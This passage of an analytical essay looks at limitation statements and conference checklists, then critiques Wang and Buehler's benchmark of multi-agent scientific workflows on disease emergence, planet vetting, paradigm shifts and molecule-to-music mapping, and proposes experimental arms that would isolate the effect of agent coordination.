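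In 2025, 90 papers had a limitations section that stated no limitation. Some proposed future work without acknowledging what the present study lacked. Authors also tended to soften their limitations by putting strong results before them or future work after them. Future work made up 40.2% of the non-limitation statements directly after a limitation, compared with 32.8% when Thaeprasit and colleagues shuffled the order within each paper. Strong results made up 17.5% of the non-limitation statements directly before one, compared with 11.8% after shuffling. These patterns do not reveal the authors' motives, and proposing future work is useful if it describes the missing test.

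Checklists have a similar problem. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, examined 73,922 checklist answers from EMNLP 2025. In the main track, they judged 44.9% of the explanations for answering "no" to be poor or in bad faith, often because the text was very short or empty. Even a full explanation is only the authors' own account of their work. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) likewise says that a checklist "verifies intention, not execution".

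In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) analysed 56,800 papers from five AI conferences between 2014 and 2024 to see whether checklists changed what authors document. They tracked seven items, including open code, open data and hardware details. The share of empirical papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% to 64%, but the improvement had begun before the checklists were introduced. Only 15 of the 35 trends (seven items at five conferences) were steeper afterwards, no more than expected by chance.

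This is fairly weak evidence that checklists fail. Some items had little room left to improve, and one conference had only two years of data after its checklist. Hardware details were an exception, and their reporting improved faster at all five conferences. At NeurIPS, the rate of improvement rose from 0.8 to 11.7 percentage points a year. Authors can supply those details in a sentence, so a checklist may work best where compliance takes little effort. It is less likely to make a team run a resource-intensive comparator.

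*Impact of adding a limitations section to abstracts of systematic reviews* (Yavchitz, Ravaud and colleagues, 2014) reports a trial that randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read an abstract with or without one or two sentences on the review's limitations. Average confidence in the results was 4.4 out of 10 with those sentences and 4.6 without them. The 95% interval for the reduction ran from −0.4 to 0.7, which excludes the one-point reduction the trial was designed to detect.

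These readers were experts, who may already have been cautious, and Yavchitz and colleagues left the abstracts' conclusions unchanged. The result suggests that adding a warning next to an unchanged claim has little effect. The study did not test what happens when authors narrow the claim itself, and narrowing the claim is the better reason to write a limitation statement. The sceptic is right about limitation statements that change nothing in the title, the abstract or the list of experiments.

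### A missing comparator stays missing

Even an excellent limitation statement adds no data. Admitting that a baseline had weaker tools makes a report more honest, but the effect of coordination remains as uncertain as before.

Readers should therefore ask what resources the missing test would have required. Some tests are impossible, such as rerunning the history of an epidemic, and others would require more resources than the rest of the study. For Station, one useful test would keep the same mixture of models but put a central planner in charge. On the planning task, three such runs would take about 132 hours of experiment time, about 4% of the more than 3,400 hours that Du and Chung already used. Building the planner would take additional work. Until someone runs this comparison or a similar one, we won't know how much of Station's lead comes from decentralization.

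## A benchmark of four scientific tasks, examined

Wang and Buehler's May 2026 benchmark has most of the safeguards that a test of coordination needs. Each of its four tasks has a frozen panel, declared scoring rules, simpler comparators, ablations or null controls, and a stated limitation. Across the four tasks, Wang and Buehler count 19 comparator or ablation arms, 11 controls or null tests, and 28 metrics.

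One task is to distinguish the emergence of a disease from stable disease activity, and another is to distinguish real planets from false alarms. A third is to recognise past paradigm shifts, the historian Thomas Kuhn's term for changes in the basic framework of a science. The last turns drug molecules into musical harmonies and checks whether drugs of the same medical class end up close together.

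Every task follows the same steps. Wang and Buehler fix the panel, then specialist agents search papers and databases and store what they find as hashed artifacts. Fixed programs turn the artifacts into a table of features. A script uses that table to calculate all the scores for the coordinated workflow and its comparators, and agents help write up the results.

### A weighted sum of flags and dates

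For diseases and planets, the table holds a yes/no flag for each channel of evidence and the year in which that channel first gave a signal. The score of case $i$ is

$$S_i=\sum_j w_j x_{ij}+\sum_j \gamma_j \ell_{ij},\qquad \ell_{ij}=\frac{\max(0,\,T_i-t_{ij})}{W_i}.$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the flag for channel $j$, and $w_j$ is its weight. The lead time $\ell_{ij}$, which has weight $\gamma_j$, is the number of years from the channel's first signal ($t_{ij}$) to the year experts recognised the event ($T_i$), divided by the length of the period under study ($W_i$).

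In the disease task, each of the three flags has a weight of 0.20. The lead times have weights of 0.15 for climate, 0.15 for ecology and 0.10 for epidemiology. Suppose experts recognised an outbreak in 2015, the period is ten years, and the first signals came in 2007 from climate data, in 2010 from mosquito surveys and in 2014 from medical reports. The outbreak scores

$$0.60+0.15(0.8)+0.15(0.5)+0.10(0.1)=0.805.$$

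A control with the same climate and mosquito signals but no medical signal scores 0.595.

Wang and Buehler attribute the disease result partly to the temporal order of the signals, but no term in this sum depends on that order or on two channels together. If the mosquitoes had come in 2007 and the climate signal in 2010, the outbreak would still score 0.805, because those two lead times have equal weights.

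Dates contribute at most 0.10 to the score in the planet task, compared with 0.40 for diseases. In the paradigm-shift task, the program learns its weights from the other pairs. The music task measures distances between drugs instead.

| Task | Panel | Coordinated workflow | Summary comparator | Other comparators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease emergence (AUROC) | 12 events, 12 controls | 0.944 | 0.736 | Ecology only 0.667; epidemiology only 0.625; climate only 0.583 |
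| Planet vetting (AUROC) | 12 planets, 12 false positives | 0.955 | 0.951 | No follow-up 0.851; dip shape and star 0.781; dip shape only 0.708 |
| Paradigm shifts (AUROC) | 16 shifts, 16 controls | 0.969 | 0.969 | Scripted bibliometrics 0.969; citations only 0.969; vocabulary only 0.844; funding only 0.531 |
| Molecules into music: three nearest neighbours in the same class | 16 drugs | 13 of 48 | None | Best chemistry baseline 14 of 48; random formulas, on average, 10.75 of 48 |
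| Molecules into music: nearest neighbour in the same class | The same 16 drugs | 11 of 16 | None | Chemical fingerprints 5 of 16; physical and chemical properties 3 of 16 |

On panels this small, readers can convert an AUROC back into a count of correctly ordered pairs. Twelve events and 12 controls make 144 pairs, so an AUROC of 0.944 means the workflow ordered 136 of them correctly.

### Disease emergence: a gain that comes from dates

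The 12 events include the arrival of West Nile virus in North America, Zika in the Americas and the mosquito *Aedes albopictus* in Europe. Each control is a related disease or carrier whose activity stayed stable in the same region and period. This matching strengthens the panel because a method cannot succeed just by recognising which regions are warm.

The workflow orders 136 pairs correctly, and the comparator that Wang and Buehler call a single-agent baseline orders 106. The comparator's score is the fraction of the three channels that show a signal, calculated without an agent or any dates. The workflow weights the three channel flags equally, so they contribute 0.6 times the same fraction to its score. The two methods differ only in the workflow's use of lead times, which therefore accounts for the whole gain of 30 pairs.

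Under the equal-information rule, the comparator should have the dates too. One obvious way to add them is to use the workflow's own formula, and a script that applies that formula to the frozen table will score 0.944. The result is therefore evidence that dates help, but not that specialist agents do.

The single-channel comparators seem to have lacked dates as well. On this panel, a yes/no flag that appears in $d$ more events than controls has an AUROC of $0.5+d/24$. The published scores for climate, epidemiology and ecology fit this formula exactly, with $d$ equal to 2, 3 and 4. Scores that also used the year of the first signal would be unlikely to fit it all three times. The workflow's lead of 0.277 over the best single channel therefore combines the effects of using more channels and adding dates. An arm with only the ecology flag and the ecology date would help to separate them.

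The gain over the summary comparator is probably not due to chance. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.6, the gap of 0.208 is about 2.5 standard errors, although this approximation is rough with only 24 cases.

A bigger question is how Wang and Buehler dated the controls. They declared a first-signal year for every event, but their main text does not give the rule for controls. Lead time runs up to the year when experts recognised an event, and a stable disease has no such year. If a control without a date gets a lead time of zero, lead time will separate events from controls by construction. If a control is instead dated from the first local report of a disease present for decades, its lead time will be very long and it may outrank the events. The frozen files include a source for every row, so Wang and Buehler could settle this by publishing the rule beside the controls'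 dates.

Some features also overlap with the labels. Wang and Buehler chose controls that lacked an epidemiological signal comparable to that of the events, and epidemiology is one of the three channels. The epidemiology flag appeared in only three more events than controls, perhaps because a stable disease also produces case reports, but the selection rule may still have affected the epidemiological dates. The ecology channel has a similar problem. It records whether a carrier has established itself, and one of the events is the spread of *Aedes albopictus* into Europe. For that event, the channel detects the event itself rather than an early sign of it.

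The workflow detected all 12 events, with a median lead time of five years. Both figures are retrospective, and someone looking for the first sign of a known epidemic has a good chance of finding one. The main text also gives no false-alarm rate at the same threshold. Without one, the 100% detection rate is hard to interpret, because a method that raised an alarm for every case would also achieve it.

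Wang and Buehler illustrate the mechanism with 24 years of climate records from Dakar. Rain during La Niña, a recurring cooling of the Pacific, fills containers where mosquitoes breed, and adults emerge about 12 days later. The explanation is plausible, but it concerns days, not years, and the score does not include any such chain of events.

### Planet vetting: a gap of half a pair

The planet panel contains 12 confirmed planets and 12 candidates from the same period that astronomers later rejected. The four channels are the shape of the dip in starlight, the suitability of the star, agreement with archival observations, and follow-up confirmation, such as a measurement of the star's wobble.

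The workflow orders 137.5 of the 144 pairs correctly, and the simple fraction of channels orders 137. A single broken tie could produce this gap. Wang and Buehler call the two methods effectively tied and claim only that separating the channels gives a better record of the evidence. Their reading is fair, although 24 cases are too few to rule out a difference of 0.05 in either direction.

The score depends heavily on the follow-up confirmation channel. Removing it lowers the number of correctly ordered pairs by 15, to 122.5. But astronomers often confirm a planet by making these follow-up measurements, so the channel may record the decision that produced the label. Other channels have a milder version of this problem. For example, astronomers reject some candidates because the dip looks like that of two eclipsing stars, and the shape flag records the same judgement.

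The version without follow-up is therefore more informative. It is also closer to how astronomers would use such a tool, since they vet candidates partly to decide which ones to observe with a telescope. It scores 0.851, compared with 0.708 for the dip's shape alone and 0.781 for the shape and the star together, which is probably the benchmark's best evidence that combining channels helps. Wang and Buehler could test whether the weighted formula contributes anything by comparing it with a plain sum of the same three flags. They could also score follow-up confirmation alone to show how much of the 0.955 comes from the feature closest to the label.

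### Paradigm shifts: one signal may decide everything

The 16 shifts in the panel include plate tectonics, dated to about 1965, and the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9, dated to about 2012. Agents gathered evidence on citations, changes in vocabulary and funding. The workflow, the equal-weight summary, a scripted bibliometric method and citations alone all have an AUROC of 0.969. Wang and Buehler state that coordination brought no measured advantage here.

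Four different methods have the same score to three decimal places, which is odd. An AUROC of 0.969 on this panel is equivalent to ranking 248 of the 256 shift-control pairs correctly. A yes/no flag would give that score if it appeared in 15 of the 16 shifts and no controls. Those 15 shifts would each rank above all 16 controls, giving 240 pairs, and the last shift would tie with all 16, adding 8 because each tie counts as half. The workflow also ranks 15 of the 16 shifts above their own controls, which is consistent with such a flag because the matched-pair formula counts a tie as a failure.

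The published features include such a flag, which records whether a signal was present. The flag may not decide the result, since other patterns can also give 248 pairs. But if it does, the learned weights hardly matter, and the important question is who set the flag and whether they knew which topics were shifts.

The paper's results and methods sections also list different comparators. Both include the equal-weight summary, but the results add scripted bibliometrics and three arms that use only citations, only vocabulary or only funding. The methods instead add four comparators, which use lead time alone, the detection flag alone, vocabulary divergence alone, and statistical significance together with vocabulary divergence.

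Some of these may be the same arms under different names. "Scripted bibliometrics" could be the lead-time arm. But the funding arm, which scored 0.531, has no counterpart. The methods give five features for each topic: the detection flag, the lead time scaled in two ways, the significance of the signal and the divergence in vocabulary. None measures funding or is specific to citations.

Wang and Buehler conclude that citations dominate. That conclusion does not follow if their citation arm is really the detection flag and the flag draws on several kinds of evidence. A list of the columns each arm uses would resolve the question.

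The paper also reports a calibration error of 0.6243 and warns readers not to treat the scores as probabilities. The warning is justified, because on a panel that is half shifts and half controls, a method that gave every topic a score of 0.5 would have a calibration error of zero by the usual definition.

### Molecules into music: six drugs and a missing comparator

Wang and Buehler report that their musical map of the 16 drugs is 7.2% worse than the best chemistry baseline on one measure and 120.0% better on another. Both percentages come from small counts. On the first measure, same-class drugs fill 13 of the map's 48 nearest-neighbour places, compared with 14 for the baseline. On the second, the closest neighbour belongs to the same class for 11 of the 16 drugs, compared with 5 for Morgan fingerprints, a standard code for the chemical groups in a molecule.

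If the two counts come from the same map, 11 of the 13 same-class neighbours are closest neighbours, and only 2 are among the 32 second- and third-closest. Shuffled labels would give about 4 in those 32 places by chance, and whichever chemistry baseline reached 14 has at least 9 there. The musical map evidently puts some drugs of the same class next to each other without grouping whole classes together.

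The adjusted Rand index, a standard measure of how well clusters match known classes, supports this. It is 0.083 here, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The 11 successes are also not independent, because two drugs that are each other's closest neighbours count twice.

In the ablation, Wang and Buehler removed the measurements of three-dimensional shape, and the number of drugs with a closest neighbour in the same class fell from 11 to 6. The number for Morgan fingerprints, which describe flat structures, was 5, so most of the six-drug gain may come from information about shape that the fingerprints lack. A fair baseline would calculate similarity from all the same measurements, including shape, without converting them into harmonies.

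The random formulas come closest to this comparator. On the first measure, they achieve about two thirds of the map's gain over shuffled labels. For closest neighbours, where the map does best, the main text reports a comparison with chance ($p=0.0004$) but no average for random formulas. If random formulas also placed nine or ten drugs next to one of the same class, the musical rule would add very little.

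The choice of classes also matters. The paper cites diazepam and fluoxetine as an example of recovered structure because they are close in the musical map despite having dissimilar fingerprints. Both are in the psychotropic class, but diazepam is a sedative and fluoxetine is an antidepressant, so the pair would count as a mistake under a finer classification.

### Exchange, blinding and the date of the freeze

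In all four tasks, the script scores every arm from the same frozen table. The agents may have exchanged a great deal while filling it in, but no arm uses a table filled in by agents working alone. The benchmark therefore compares formulas without varying the exchange between agents, and the "single-agent baseline" is one of these formulas.

This could hide a benefit of coordination as easily as exaggerate one. Any benefit from the agents' exchanges during the search is already in the table, so every arm shares it. The tie on planets therefore doesn't show how useful, if at all, those exchanges were while the agents gathered evidence.

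Wang and Buehler describe no procedure for hiding the labels from whoever extracted the evidence. This problem mostly doesn't affect the music task, because software calculates the features from molecular structures. It is worse in the disease task, because Wang and Buehler assembled the events and controls before they extracted the first-signal years.

Dates are especially easy to bias. A reader who knows a region had an epidemic can keep looking until an earlier paper turns up, but stop at the first paper for a control. The disease flags have only four possible totals, so they probably leave many pairs tied, and moving a date by one year is enough to break a tie. This bias could account for a fair number of the 30 pairs that the workflow gained. With only 24 cases, a second reader who doesn't know the outcomes could check every date.

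As discussed in the section on predefined scoring, readers also can't check from the paper whether the panels and code were frozen before the first scores. Wang and Buehler disclose that they used a language model to help edit the code that generates the benchmark while preparing the manuscript. The edits may have been cosmetic, but a reader would need the earlier code to confirm that. The files are in a public repository, whose history may help if it includes the panels and code from before the first scores.

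### The three regimes

From the four tasks, Wang and Buehler derive three regimes:

- **Distributed evidence:** each source covers only part of the phenomenon, as with diseases and planets, and the workflow beats any single channel.
- **One dominant channel:** a single source already separates the cases, as citations do for paradigm shifts, and coordination mainly adds provenance and interpretation.
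- **Representation:** the aim is a new way to see the data, as with the harmonies, and not a better prediction.

The distinction between distributed evidence and a dominant channel is useful, but it describes the evidence rather than the agents. Anyone planning a multi-agent workflow could first check which applies with a script that scores each channel alone and then their sum on development cases. If one channel does as well as the sum, a team of agents is unlikely to improve accuracy by combining the channels, though it may still help collect them.

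Wang and Buehler also defined the regimes after the results were in, and based each on one or two tasks. They could test the regimes by predicting which one each new task belongs to before scoring any of the tasks, then counting how often the predictions were right.

They report both ties and acknowledge that the panels are small and retrospective, that historians may dispute the dates of paradigm shifts, and that astronomers may reclassify candidates. They also write that dividing a task among several agents "does not automatically outperform a strong single-agent combined baseline", and they warn against treating the number of agents as a source of performance.

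The paper accurately describes the disease result, concluding that lead times carry information beyond the presence or absence of signals. But the discussion goes too far in crediting the gain to a "coordinated composite", as does the title in referring to coordinated agents that improve inference. Based on this task, a better title would be "Dates of first signals help to separate past disease emergences from stable controls".

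### Arms that would test coordination

To test coordination, Wang and Buehler would need to vary the exchange between agents while they gather evidence, while they reach a conclusion, or both. They could keep their panels and their formula and add these arms:

| Arm | Who gathers the evidence | Exchange between agents | Who scores the cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team gathers | Specialist agents | Normal, while gathering | Formula |
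| Isolated agents gather | The same specialists | None | Formula |
| Misdirected exchange | The same specialists | Reports about the wrong case | Formula |
| One agent gathers | One agent with every tool | None | Formula |
| Team judges | Nobody; all use one frozen table | Normal, while judging | Specialist agents |
| Isolated agents judge | Nobody; same table | None | The same specialists, with their scores averaged |
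| One agent judges | Nobody; same table | None | One agent |

The difference between the arms where specialists gather evidence with and without exchange measures how coordination affects the table. The corresponding difference between the judging arms measures how it affects the conclusion. Applying the formula to the same frozen table also provides a baseline for all three judging arms. All arms within a group should use the same model and token budget.

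Agents in ScienceClaw × Infinite exchange results through the index of requests, the ArtifactReactor and posts on the Infinite platform, so testers would have to switch off all three to isolate the agents. They would also have to clear the agents' memories. Wang and colleagues describe a journal, an investigation tracker and a knowledge graph that persist from one six-hourly cycle to the next, and any of these could hold information from another agent. In the benchmark, specialist agents gathered evidence with designated tools, so a single agent would need every specialist's tools.

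For each case, the artifact records could show whether an artifact from one agent had a parent from another before the table was complete, and so whether exchange between agents could have affected the result. The statistics in the system's first paper do not fully show this. In its four investigations, between 12% and 48% of artifacts combined or transformed results from several sources, but one agent can do that on its own.

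*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) shows one way to design the isolated arm. It compared teams of agents that shared notes and files with the best result from the same number of isolated agents. Every agent had the same model, tools and resources. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games with unexplained rules, teams of five Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents solved 8.0% of games, while the best of five isolated agents solved 2.2%. It took the best of 33 isolated agents to match the team.

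Higher token use does not explain that result. The teams wrote nearly twice as many tokens as five isolated agents, but a group of isolated agents large enough to match the teams' performance wrote 4.9 times as many as the teams did. The teams solved one game 65% of the time, although none of 64 single attempts at it succeeded.

Park and colleagues think exchange works when agents have enough compute and can tell whether another agent's idea is an improvement. In these games, clearing a level confirms the improvement. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the feedback is less reliable, two communicating agents did no better than two separate attempts. An agent that looks for the first sign of an epidemic gets no confirmation that it has found the right year. Exchange may therefore help less with Wang and Buehler's tasks than with games, and agents could pass a wrong date to each other.

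A scientific panel would need two changes. Testers can choose the best isolated result only when they know which one succeeded, so a panel with hidden labels needs a fixed rule for merging the results. Park and colleagues prompted each agent in a team to pursue a distinct approach, so isolated agents should start with different approaches too. Otherwise, part of the team's gain may come from variety alone.

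The new arms should have separate measures of how much evidence the agents found and how accurate it was. *ST-Bench* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared multi-agent workflows with single agents, all using GPT-5, on 100 data-analysis tasks from Earth science. Nine of the ten workflows beat the cheapest single-agent baseline, and the best had nearly three times its score. But most of the gain came from producing a realistic result for more of the queries. When both kinds of system produced one, the quality was about the same.

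This can happen because Cheng and colleagues multiply the share of queries with a realistic result by the share of targets that those results meet. If a single agent produces realistic results for 30% of queries and a team does so for 90%, and both meet 60% of the targets, they score 0.18 and 0.54. The team scores three times as high without being better at analysis. In the disease task, a team might likewise fill in more flags and dates without getting a larger share of them right.

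Their workflows had also been optimised on training queries. Wang and Buehler should likewise tune on development cases, giving every arm the same amount of tuning. The best workflow took about four times as long as a single agent, but a faster one kept most of the benefit and took less than twice as long as a single agent.

Each arm needs several runs. In *The Agentic Scientist* (2026), a study of coding agents that improve programs, workers without access to shared knowledge still found strong programs but took longer. Results also varied substantially between runs. With a single run of each arm, Wang and Buehler could easily mistake this variation for an effect of exchange. Gao and colleagues take a similar precaution in AutoScientists, which uses a second random seed to recheck any improvement small enough to be noise before accepting it.

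The planet task would be the best one to start with, because astronomers have confirmed thousands of planets, whereas well-documented disease emergences are scarce. Leaving out follow-up confirmation would remove the feature closest to the label and leave room for improvement above 0.851. If isolated agents score about 0.85 and the two arms' scores have a correlation of 0.6, a panel would need about 190 planets and 190 false positives for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.05. Cases that astronomers settled after the model's training cutoff would be safest, and agents should see codes instead of candidates' names, and only documents that predate each decision.
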